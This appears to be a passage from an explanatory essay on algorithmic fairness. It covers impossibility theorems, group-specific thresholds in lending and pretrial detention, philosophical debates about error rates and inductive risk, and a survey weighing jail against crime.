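y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x).

With x at 0.7, y must be 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 50%, but 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 20%. The two groups can share both averages only if x is 1 and y is 0. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it also limits a panel of human experts. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to one of the two exceptions.

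### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out closing every gap completely, but they don't imply that narrowing one gap widens another. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, if better data raised PPV and TPR from 0.6 to 0.9 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 10% and 2.5%. The gap between them would shrink from 30 percentage points to 7.5, and no other gap would open. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) nevertheless draws the usual lesson that practitioners must choose which trade-off to accept.

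Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. They show by analysis and in experiments on five datasets that, when such gaps are allowed, many models can satisfy parity in false positives, false negatives and PPV together, even if base rates differ moderately. For example, suppose the base rate is 50% in one group and 40% in another. A rule with a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 40% in the first group, and a PPV of 76% and a false negative rate of 38% in the second, has false positive rates of 15% and 13%.

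This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which describes what happens as the tolerance approaches zero. But a tolerance measured in percentage points can be too easy to meet. Bell and colleagues find that more models qualify when the institution can act on only a few people, and the identity suggests one reason, which is that a low TPR shrinks the gap between false positive rates. If two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and both have a PPV of 80% and a TPR of only 20%, their false positive rates are 5% and 1.25%. The difference is under four points, yet innocent people in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged.

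A developer can also require calibration in the scores and equal error rates in the decisions, as Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) do in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. The earlier theorems apply both criteria to the same output. Suppose a rule has a TPR of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, again with base rates of 50% and 20%. Among the people it acts on, 89% are true cases in the first group and 67% in the second. Among the people it passes over, the shares are 18% and 5%. If the developer scores each person with the percentage for their group and decision, the scores are calibrated, and a single threshold of 50% reproduces the decisions with their equal error rates.

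Reich and Vijaykumar work out when such scores exist and how to find the most accurate ones. Applied to COMPAS, their method removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. The method needs sufficiently informative data, and more informative data make it easier. It also leaves PPV unequal, as the identity requires. The final threshold is the same for every group, but the scores depend on group membership, so the method moves the different treatment of groups from the rule into the score.

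Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjust a trained model's outputs to keep violations of independence, separation and predictive parity small at the same time, and report little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites work of this kind to argue that conflicts between metrics need not impede responsible development. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) is more cautious, proving that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair. It finds that approximate fairness is possible, but that the more base rates differ, the more fairness a developer must give up to keep the same predictive power.

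### What each criterion does to the rule

A fairness criterion usually changes the rule by giving each group its own threshold. In an invented example, a bank has calibrated scores for 1,000 applicants from the east of a city and 1,000 from the west. It earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses one on each default, so its most profitable threshold is 0.5.

| Score | East: applicants | East: would repay | West: applicants | West: would repay |
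|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 550 | 495 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 105 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 660 | 1,000 | 440 |

The next table gives the most profitable rule under each requirement, with the figure for the east first.

| Requirement | Loans | Good borrowers who get a loan (TPR) | Loans repaid (PPV) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
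| None (one threshold) | 700 and 400 | 91% and 73% | 86% and 80% | 740 |
| Equal TPR | 700 and 600 | 91% and 91% | 86% and 67% | 700 |
| Equal PPV | 800 and 400 | 97% and 73% | 80% and 80% | 720 |
| Equal share of loans | 600 and 600 | 80% and 91% | 88% and 67% | 660 |

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that, with no fairness requirement, the best rule for pretrial detention applies the same risk threshold to defendants of every race. That threshold is the number of violent crimes a detention must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. The paper also proves that if detention rates or false positive rates must be equal across races, the best rule generally needs a different threshold for each race. A court might then detain white defendants above a risk of 10% and Black defendants above 20%, so it would release a Black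 defendant with a 15% risk and detain a white defendant with the same risk.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard a single threshold as a form of equality too, since it holds everyone to the same standard. That argument assumes that defendants with the same predicted risk of arrest pose the same danger. They may not if the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, and a single threshold would then hold Black and white defendants to different standards.

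Hardt and colleagues defend group-specific thresholds. To equalise TPR in the example, the bank lowers the western threshold to 0.4 and loses 40 units of profit. The bank bears this loss and can reduce it by collecting data that predict better for westerners. Under the single threshold, good borrowers in the west bear the burden of the uncertainty. Equalising TPR also raises the western false positive rate from 14% to 36%, which is closer to the other group's 29%, but it widens the gap in PPV. For full separation, a bank may need lotteries as well as separate thresholds, because thresholds alone can't always equalise both error rates. In their study of US credit scores, Hardt and colleagues found that independence cost a lender much more than equal opportunity did.

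In the example, the bank equalizes PPV by lowering the threshold for the east, the group that already gets more loans. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives the best decision rules under this criterion and finds that they often hold the disadvantaged group to a higher standard. In one of its simulations, with base rates of 39% and 60%, the thresholds are 0.44 for the disadvantaged group and 0.08 for the other.

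The rule can reject the applicants in a group who are most likely to repay. In another simulation, the group with the base rate of 60% is only a tenth of the other group's size. The bank earns the most when the PPV is 56% in both groups, and it lowers the small group's PPV to that level by refusing everyone whose chance of repaying is above 84%. Full sufficiency, when it is possible, requires even more complicated rules. Baumann and colleagues prove that in every group but one, the best such rule accepts some people and rejects others who are more likely to repay.

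This is a strong objection to imposing sufficiency as a constraint on decisions, but not to checking it. Northpointe got similar predictive values in Broward County without having to turn away good candidates. The problem arises when a decision-maker has to force the values to match.

### How equal acceptance can hurt the group it favours

These criteria all assess a decision when it is made, but a loan also affects the borrower later. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A borrower with a 40% chance of repaying then loses 40 points on average. In the example, lending to westerners above a single threshold of 0.5 raises the average score in the west by 8 points. Also lending to the 200 people with a 40% chance of repaying, as both the equal-TPR and equal-share rules do, cancels that gain.

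*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) simulated this effect with data on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal acceptance rates led to so much lending to Black applicants that their expected credit scores fell. When a default cost ten times what the bank earned on a repaid loan, it lent more cautiously to everyone, and equal acceptance rates did not lower those scores. Neither equal opportunity nor profit maximisation lowered the group's expected scores in these simulations, but the example above shows that equal opportunity can come close to doing so. Credit scores are also a narrow measure of welfare, since they leave out what borrowers do with the money.

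Changes of this kind also affect the impossibility results. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that the classic theorems treat base rates as fixed, and instead lets them change as people respond to the decision rule. If a lending policy changes how many people repay, the policy partly causes the gap in base rates that makes the fairness criteria conflict.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

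The conflict matters less if some of the criteria have nothing to do with fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) uses a case about coins to argue that some don't. People in two rooms each hold a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reports the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above one half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that room A has 60 coins with an 80% chance of heads and 40 with a 5% chance, and room B has 50 with a 60% chance and 50 with a 40% chance. Suppose also that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

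| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Coins predicted to land heads | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| True positive rate | 48 of 50 (96%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 12 of 50 (24%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Positive predictive value | 48 of 60 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Hedden argues that the algorithm is perfectly fair to everyone in both rooms but violates independence, separation and sufficiency. Because a condition that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate is not necessary for fairness, Hedden concludes that none of the usual criteria is necessary, except possibly calibration within groups, which the algorithm satisfies.

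The premise about violations is simple arithmetic and holds here even though the base rates are equal. The premise about necessity is sound if fairness has the same requirements for every kind of prediction, but a criterion could be necessary for some kinds and not others. The premise that the algorithm is fair also seems right for coins, because the label contains everything anyone could know about the coin, the rooms play no part in the prediction, and no other algorithm could do better for anybody.

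Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that this premise doesn't hold for most predictions about people. Hedden's algorithm uses information about the individual coin, whereas a tool like COMPAS predicts what one person will do from records of what similar people did. They consider this difference morally important. A defendant can object to being judged by the conduct of others, and the objection is stronger if the tool's categories are cruder for that defendant's group.

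The reply shows that Hedden's coin case can't settle whether fairness to defendants requires equal error rates, but it doesn't show that they are required. Error rates are still worth checking in practice because they can expose problems that calibration hides. In the earlier example, where recent immigrants all get a score of 0.75, their true positive rate would be zero.

Deborah Hellman and Robert Long disagree about how much such gaps mean. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat people. Hellman therefore looks at each group's ratio of false positives to false negatives, which indicates how a rule balances the two errors. On Hellman's view, a difference in this ratio between groups is a reason to suspect unfairness but isn't unfair in itself. ProPublica's data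 had about 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants.

Long (2021), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, argues that equality of false positive rates is irrelevant to fairness. The COMPAS figures can support this view. Of 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, 805 had higher-risk scores. If the police had arrested another 1,795 Black people who posed no risk, and COMPAS had given them all low scores, the false positive rate would have fallen from 45% to 22%, slightly below the white rate. Nobody would have been better off, and 1,795 people would have been arrested needlessly.

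This objection rules out treating the false positive rate as a measure of fairness on its own. It doesn't apply to Hellman's ratio, which doesn't count people correctly given low scores. But Hellman's ratio also differs between the two rooms of coins, at 6 in room A and 1 in room B, even though there is no unfairness. Hellman claims only that a gap is a reason to investigate. That therefore seems right, and a regulator who treated the gap as proof of unfairness would be wrong about the coins.

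### Fair predictions and just rules

Kuppler and colleagues (2022) suggest in *From fair predictions to just decisions?* that the debate has confused fairness with justice. They treat fairness as a property of the prediction and justice as a property of the rule that allocates a good. This reverses the usage of Scantamburlo and colleagues, who hold that only a decision system can be fair, though both groups want to separate the statistics from the moral choice. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), an earlier paper by Kuppler and colleagues, argues that work on algorithmic fairness often ignores who should get how much.

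"Error fairness", a proposed criterion for predictions, requires errors to be unrelated to any characteristic of the person, whether or not the law protects it. A tool that systematically misjudged left-handed people would be unfair, even though no discrimination law covers them. A proposed test is to regress the errors on everything known about the candidates and check how much of the variation this explains, though it can't test characteristics missing from the data.

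For rules, they offer four principles:

- **Equality** calls for a lottery, or for whichever allocation makes final outcomes most equal.
- **Desert** gives the good to people who have earned it, for example by effort or contribution.
- **Need** gives it to those who are furthest from an acceptable condition.
- **Efficiency** gives it to those who would gain the most.

The same prediction can support opposite decision rules. A university department that predicts researchers' future citations could interview the top tenth of job applicants, based on desert, and offer career support to the bottom tenth of its staff, based on need. Kuppler and colleagues don't say which principle is correct, but they expect the choice to depend on the setting and to involve bargaining, as it does when a city such as Amsterdam has to pick a criterion for screening welfare applications.

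They are also too optimistic in claiming that fairness and justice, so understood, never need to be traded off. When the target is a yes-or-no outcome, a person with a score of 0.9 has an error of either 0.1 or 0.9, while a person with a score of 0.5 always has an error of 0.5. Errors therefore depend on whatever characteristics determine the score. Strict error fairness is possible only if prediction is perfect or if everyone has the same chance of a positive outcome, much like the two exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. The paper acknowledges that its standard may be unattainable and calls it an aspiration. Its regression checks only whether errors average out to zero across different kinds of people, which is a weaker and more achievable standard.

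The division is still useful because it lets a decision-maker ask which pattern of benefits a rule should aim for before picking a statistic. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) takes this approach and works out fairness criteria for three theories of justice. Egalitarianism aims at equal benefits. Maximin, a strict form of priority for the worst-off, maximizes the benefit of the worst-off group. Sufficientarianism requires that every group reach an adequate level of benefit, and is unrelated to the statistical criterion called sufficiency.

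The three theories lead to different conclusions about the bank when the benefit is the share of good borrowers who get a loan. Under the single threshold, that share is 91% in the east and 73% in the west. A sufficientarian who set the minimum at 70% would accept these shares. An egalitarian would object to the gap, but could be satisfied if the bank refused about 170 more easterners and helped nobody in the west. A maximin theorist would reject that remedy and favour the lower western threshold, which raises the west's share to 91%.

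If benefit is instead measured by the average change in credit score, maximin leads to the opposite choice. The west, the group the bank serves least, gains 8 points under the single threshold and nothing under the lower one, so the bank should keep the single threshold.

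## Moral arguments about who sets the rule and whether to decide by prediction

Somebody has to choose between these theories of justice and decide how bad each kind of error is. Scantamburlo and colleagues leave such choices to the decision-maker and ask the modeler for good probabilities. Philosophers of science argued about a similar division of labour in the 1950s.

### Can scientists leave the values to others?

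Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of being wrong when the evidence is incomplete. It has four premises:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence for it is strong enough.
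4. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.

If the premises are true, scientists make value judgments while doing science, not only when they choose what to study. Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Most people would demand much stronger evidence for the drug. The threshold formula gives the same result. If wrongly accepting the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the drug should be accepted only if the probability that it is safe is above 99.9%. If the ratio for the buckles is nine, 90% is enough.

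Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment but rejected the premise that a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample show that a batch of polio vaccine is 99% likely to be free of active virus. That might be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey, but not for a doctor inoculating a child. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the decision will be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to give both of them the probability and let each decide using their own values, which amounts to keeping the values in the decision rule and out of the score.

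Jeffrey was less sure of this solution than later readers have been. Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that Jeffrey wrote only that the argument seemed to lead to this solution, and saw "great difficulties" with it. One was that it requires a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Another was that it looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities to them.

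Rudner had also anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses of that kind either. This is plausible for a scientist's own degree of belief, which doesn't have to involve a decision, but less so for a model, which someone has to decide to release. If 160 of 200 past borrowers with a score of 0.80 repaid, the true repayment rate for such borrowers could easily be anywhere from 74% to 85%. The developer can report that range too, but still has to decide when to stop testing, and that decision matters more for a model used in court than for one that recommends films. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by appealing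 to the difference between private and public decisions.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, attack Rudner's argument more directly. They hold that scientists can set standards of evidence on scientific grounds alone, and that using social values would make conclusions less justified, because people disagree about those values in ways that evidence can't resolve. But they distinguish between having enough evidence for science and having enough for a practical decision. Detaining a defendant is a practical decision, so even if their argument about science is right, the threshold for detention still depends on values.

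### Values inside the model

Jeffrey's solution works only if the probabilities don't already contain somebody's value judgments. Sterkenburg summarises a 2022 paper in which the philosopher Justin Biddle finds value judgments at six stages of developing tools that predict reoffending. Developers have to frame the problem, choose the data, balance accuracy against explainability, pick a conception of fairness, choose what the model outputs, and decide how much to disclose about it.

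Some of these choices are compatible with Jeffrey's view. If a court asks for the probability of a violent crime instead of any arrest, it is choosing which hypothesis it wants evaluated, and the modeler can still evaluate it impartially. The division of labour no longer holds when the modeler chooses the target for the court, perhaps because arrest data are easier to get.

Judgments about which errors are worse can also enter through training. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) describes a bank that trains a model to accept or reject credit applicants. The loss function, which measures how bad the model's errors are during training, penalizes rejecting a good customer and accepting a bad one by different amounts. A bank that values security over risk-taking sets a higher penalty for accepting a bad customer. Two banks with the same data but different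 values therefore end up with different model parameters. Karaca concludes, contrary to Jeffrey, that modelers can't avoid making social value judgments, but that measuring how well a finished model fits the test data involves no such judgment.

This example doesn't refute Jeffrey, because the bank has built its decision rule into the model, so the model outputs decisions instead of probabilities. Elkan's advice was to train on the unaltered data and account for the costs afterwards, when setting the threshold. That would move these values out of the model and into the decision, where Jeffrey wanted them. Karaca's point holds for the many developers who don't do this.

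In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson makes the broader claim that even standards that look purely scientific, such as simplicity, can carry social values. When US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992, the recommended dose was the same for men and women, because the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. About twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Johnson argues that treating everyone alike was the simpler theory because researchers took men as the standard case. It was also a factual mistake, which better evidence could have exposed without any appeal to social values, though somebody first had to think the difference was worth looking for.

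Johnson also considers whether Jeffrey's reply could rescue COMPAS. According to the developer's guide, COMPAS is used only in assessment, the first of five stages of managing a case, and practitioners interpret the results and act on them. So a defender could say that COMPAS only reports a risk and that the judge supplies the values. Johnson answers that scores do sway judges, so producing one has consequences the developer should consider. Johnson adds that most machine learning programs go beyond probabilities and classify people, so even if Jeffrey's reply succeeds, it covers few of the systems in use.

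Sterkenburg accepts that values are unavoidable in machine learning but thinks Johnson's argument obscures the scientific reasons that also shape an algorithm. The example is a 1989 neural network that learned to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. Its designers built in the assumption that a useful feature, such as a short stroke, can appear anywhere in the image. They did so for scientific reasons, since the assumption is true of handwriting and helps the network generalise to new digits. They measured errors by squared differences instead of counting mistakes, partly for the practical reason that their training method needed a smooth function. The decision to automate postcode reading, which could replace human workers, was neither purely scientific nor purely practical. Sterkenburg treats the choice of outputs and loss function as part of stating the problem, before any learning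 starts, but admits that the boundary is blurred in practice.

Sterkenburg's distinction is a better guide to who should decide what than the claim that everything is value-laden. A court has no special insight into whether strokes can appear anywhere in an image, but a software company has no authority to decide whether a violent crime matters more than a missed court date. The modeler should therefore bring value judgments like this one to the decision-maker, even when they come up during training.

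### Objections to deciding by prediction

Some critics think certain decisions shouldn't rest on predictions about individuals, whoever sets the threshold. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes this case against systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and base decisions about them on those predictions. It argues that such systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, efficiency and fairness. The table pairs the paper's seven objections with cases from other sources.

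| Objection | A case that illustrates it |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Two students are equally likely to drop out, one because of bad grades and one to found a company, and tutoring would help only the first |
| The target may not be what the decision is about | A court that cares about crimes uses a model that predicts arrests |
| The training data may not match the place where the rule is used | A hospital adopts a model from a place where the disease is twice as common |
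| Nobody can predict people's lives very accurately | A model with detailed German records explained 15% of the variance in how long people stayed unemployed |
| Changing the algorithm can't fix unequal performance between groups | A bank knows too little about recent immigrants to tell good risks from bad |
| Letting people contest decisions uses up the savings from automation | A welfare office has to pay staff to hear appeals against accusations of fraud |
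| People adapt to the rule | Job applicants learn to put a bookshelf behind them in video interviews |

The last case is based on a test reported by Narayanan, one of the paper's authors. Journalists gave Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants from video, the same recording with and without a bookshelf digitally added to the background. The version with the bookshelf scored much higher.

Most of these objections are empirical, and their force varies by use. A hospital can recalibrate a borrowed model, and a bank may be able to collect better data on immigrants. Wang and colleagues don't need every objection to be decisive in every case, because they put the burden of proof on the developer. That burden seems reasonable when a system can deprive people of liberty or income, but less so when it decides who gets an optional reminder.

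### Treating people as risks

A different objection would apply even to a very accurate system. Narayanan asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people because of their risk is meant to prevent future crimes instead of punishing past ones. Critics argue that this fails to respect people as responsible agents, who can still choose to obey the law, and that it changes the purpose of justice from rehabilitating people to incapacitating them. Narayanan presents this as an important debate and doesn't take a side.

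Suppose a court detains ten people who each have a 90% chance of committing a crime if released. On average, one of them would not have committed a crime, and all ten lose their liberty for something they haven't done. A more accurate model would reduce mistakes, but it would not give anyone detained the chance to choose not to commit a crime. Surveys such as Stevenson and Mayson's can estimate how bad people think jail is compared with crime, but those estimates won't persuade someone who thinks the state may not trade one person's liberty for the safety of others.

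This objection, though, applies to preventive detention with or without an algorithm. A judge who jails a defendant on a hunch is also treating that person as a risk, so removing the score wouldn't solve the problem. The objection is much weaker when a prediction leads to an offer of help, such as tutoring for a pupil who is predicted to fail, because the person can decline it.

### Reasons and appeal

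Even if it is acceptable to decide by prediction, there is a case for giving people reasons and a right of appeal. If a rule flags 1,000 people for fraud and is right about 900 of them, the other 100 need a way to show that they are innocent. Lowering the false positive rate, or making it equal between groups, would not clear the innocent people still flagged. They need reasons because they can't correct a mistake in their records if they don't know the decision relied on it.

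Narayanan regards the lack of such protections as a main cause of harm from automated decisions, especially in welfare, where systems have accused people of fraud based on flawed data and given them no way to appeal. In the Netherlands, the prime minister and the whole cabinet resigned over the scandal caused by one such system. Narayanan thinks these protections are hard to win because they require staff, and organisations often automate to save on staff. Some vendors promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

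Appeals also help with cases that nobody foresaw. Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, saw a photo of a Black child in a white family, with a caption implying that the child was their pet. Her manager wouldn't remove it, apparently because the rules didn't cover an insult that came from combining an image and a caption. The people deciding had no discretion. According to work by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein that Narayanan cites, an official who meets a strange case can rethink what the policy means before deciding, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned and can change only after feedback or new training data. A rule that abstains on unfamiliar cases would reduce this problem, provided it can recognise them and the person who takes over is free to depart from the rules.

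### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

In an essay written in 2025 and published in 2026, Narayanan argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole system around it.

Kentucky's experience with pretrial risk scores supports this view. The scores increased releases more for white defendants than for Black defendants, but within any one county the increases were similar. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, which nobody could have found by examining the scores alone.

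Hiring software is another example. Vendors advertise that it has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its tool predicts job performance. A tool that scored people at random would treat every group equally but would still make applicants perform for a machine for no good reason. Employers also tend to use these tools to fill retail and call-centre jobs rather than to hire the engineers who build them, so the burden falls mainly on people with low incomes. A fairness metric applied to one system at a time can't detect that pattern.

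These cases show that an algorithm's statistics aren't enough to judge fairness, but "category error" goes too far in suggesting that they are irrelevant. Researchers found the gap in Kentucky by comparing groups, although they compared releases rather than scores. Narayanan also stands by the view in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that unequal error rates can be a sign of discrimination in the wider system, so the rates have some bearing on fairness.

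### Choosing values by comparing policies

Narayanan's essay also raises a problem for anyone who wants the decision-maker to supply the values. Jeffrey's doctor and vet already know how bad each mistake would be. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that public officials instead compare a few policies that offer different mixes of, say, liberty and security, without first agreeing on goals. A policy counts as good if they can agree on it, even when their reasons differ. Lindblom thought they had no practical alternative. How much liberty someone would give up for more security depends on how much of each there already is, so a general ranking of the two is of little use. People also often discover what they value only by choosing between actual policies.

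Someone usually has to set an algorithm's objective in advance. Narayanan warns that if officials can't do so, the most persistent party may get its way, or the engineers may choose, possibly based on what is technically convenient. Narayanan argues that in organ transplantation, the move to algorithms has put outcomes such as the number of lives saved ahead of other ethical considerations, without much public debate.

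Officials can still use the threshold formula despite Lindblom's point, by working backwards from a choice between policies. Suppose a court compares three hypothetical rules.

| Rule | People detained | Arrests prevented |
|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 40 |
| Y | 300 | 50 |
| Z | 500 | 60 |

Moving from X to Y prevents 10 more arrests but requires 100 more detentions, or 10 for each arrest prevented. Moving from Y to Z requires 20 more detentions for each arrest prevented. Officials who choose Y are therefore willing to detain 10 more people to prevent one arrest, but not 20. This implies that they should detain someone if the chance of preventing an arrest is above a threshold between 5% and 10%. They may be shocked by that figure and change their minds, which is a good reason to calculate it. On Lindblom's view, they also shouldn't assume that the same figure would suit a city with fuller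 jails or less crime. Narayanan similarly suggests that officials may need to debate their values while the model is being built and tested, when they can see what each choice would do.

Narayanan thinks disputes over such values belong in democratic politics. In 2016, journalists found a racial gap in Amazon's free same-day delivery: white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Philosophers can propose a criterion for how much disparity is acceptable, but Narayanan expects the public to resist any that it finds unpalatable. This is a good argument about who has the authority to decide, but it doesn't show that whatever the public decides is just. A minority that the majority treats badly would still have grounds for complaint.

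### Is human discretion any better?

Critics of prediction have to compare it with the usual alternative, a person's judgment. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that human decisions have many of the same faults, and that these are harder to detect. It is hard to prove that a manager turned someone down because of race, since managers can give other reasons and may not know their own motives. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the training data and the outcome it was trained to predict, and can change one fact about an applicant to see whether the score changes. The paper stresses that this advantage depends on rules that require organisations to keep records and open them to inspection.

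Narayanan agrees that bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system than in many scattered human decisions. Narayanan also discusses a related 2018 study that compared judges' bail decisions with simulated decisions based on an algorithm's predictions. In one simulation, the algorithm could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing. Narayanan does not dispute this result but notes that it does not settle how to weigh crime against jailing.

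This reply is strong against the objection that people's lives are hard to predict, because judges have to predict them too. It does less to answer the demand for reasons and appeal. Judges who override a risk score often do so on moral grounds that the algorithm ignores, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. An analyst who counted each of these overrides as a prediction error would misjudge what the judge was trying to do. Inspection is an advantage only if somebody can carry it out, and the vendors of hiring software have so far avoided it.

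The other reply is that fairness metrics have helped people despite measuring only part of the system. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening tool after finding that it was biased against women, and a British police force changed its risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan counts these as real successes, though few. *Fairness and Machine Learning* recommends using metrics as diagnostics and never as constraints. The bank in the earlier example could satisfy a constraint of equal true positive rates just by refusing more easterners. If it used the gap in those rates as a diagnostic instead, it would ask why it was missing so many good borrowers in the west.

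## Surveys that ask people how to weigh the harms

Officials who need to compare the severity of two harms can ask people who might suffer either. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, did this for pretrial detention in the United States, where jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day. The main justification for detaining them is that some would otherwise commit crimes, but legal standards are vague about how likely such a crime must be.

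### Comparing jail with crime

Stevenson and Mayson start from two legal principles. The first comes from *United States v. Salerno* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson read this as a cost-benefit test, so detention must prevent more harm than it causes. The second is that the law forbids punishment before conviction. From this they infer that a court may not discount the detainee's suffering, and so must give detainees and crime victims the same welfare weight. A welfare weight is how much a rule counts a given benefit or harm to one person relative to the same benefit or harm to another. They take the law as given, without endorsing it.

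Stevenson and Mayson ran an online survey that asked people to compare jail and crime directly. Economists often ask how much people would pay to avoid such harms, but a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same burglary. Stevenson described the questions on UVA Law's podcast, *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a victim of crime. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and being burgled. Anyone who chose the month was then asked about a longer stay, such as a year. After a few such choices, respondents stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. They did this for burglary, robbery and serious assault.

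The questions were about the respondents themselves because Stevenson expected that people who had to compare "George" going to jail with "Maria" being burgled would assume George had done something bad and care less about his suffering.

The median respondent equated a day in jail with a burglary, three days with a robbery, and a month with a serious assault. According to *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, the pair's summary for the news site The Appeal, nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been in jail or prison, and another third that they or a loved one had been a victim of crime. The medians in these groups were almost identical to the overall medians, and answers were also very consistent across race, gender and social class.

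### From the answers to a threshold

These answers are enough to set a threshold. Let J be the harm of a period in jail and H the harm of the crime it might prevent. Detaining someone who would have committed the crime avoids H but inflicts J, so B = H − J. Detaining anyone else only inflicts J, so C = J. The earlier threshold formula, C / (B + C), then reduces to J / H. The table applies this to the median answers, treating each day in jail as equally bad and a month as 30 days.

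| Length of detention | Chance of a burglary needed | Chance of a robbery needed | Chance of a serious assault needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 33% | 3% |
| 3 days | None is enough | 100% | 10% |
| 14 days | None is enough | None is enough | 47% |
| 30 days | None is enough | None is enough | 100% |

Stevenson and Mayson round the figure for two weeks to 50%. A court could therefore justify jailing people for two weeks if half of them would otherwise have committed a serious assault in that time. Jailing one person for a month to prevent robberies would make sense only if that person would otherwise have committed ten.

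No risk assessment tool in use comes close to identifying such people. In a validation study of COMPAS that Stevenson and Mayson cite, 2.5% of the defendants in the highest risk group were arrested again for a violent offence within a month. If a court detained 200 of them for a month each, it would expect to prevent five violent crimes. By the median answer, the 200 detentions do as much harm as 200 serious assaults, 40 times the harm of the five crimes prevented. Shorter detentions wouldn't improve the ratio if the risk is spread evenly over the month, because they would prevent proportionally fewer crimes.

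### How much depends on the premises

Many people would reject the premise that a detainee's suffering counts in full. Stevenson and Mayson admit that this intuition is strong, and that it can seem unjust to give an arrested person the same weight as someone that person has credibly been accused of threatening. But a moderate discount wouldn't justify the detentions in the example, because harm to a detainee would have to count for less than a fortieth of the same harm to a victim. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts do discount detainees' welfare, perhaps because so many detainees are poor, Black or brown, or because people assume that time in jail will count towards a later sentence.

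The assumption about sentences concerns the size of the harm. A month in jail that replaces a month of later punishment adds little suffering, so the survey overstates the harm to a defendant who will be convicted and sent to prison anyway. It doesn't overstate the harm to people who will be acquitted or get probation, and a judge at a bail hearing can't know which defendants those are without prejudging the case.

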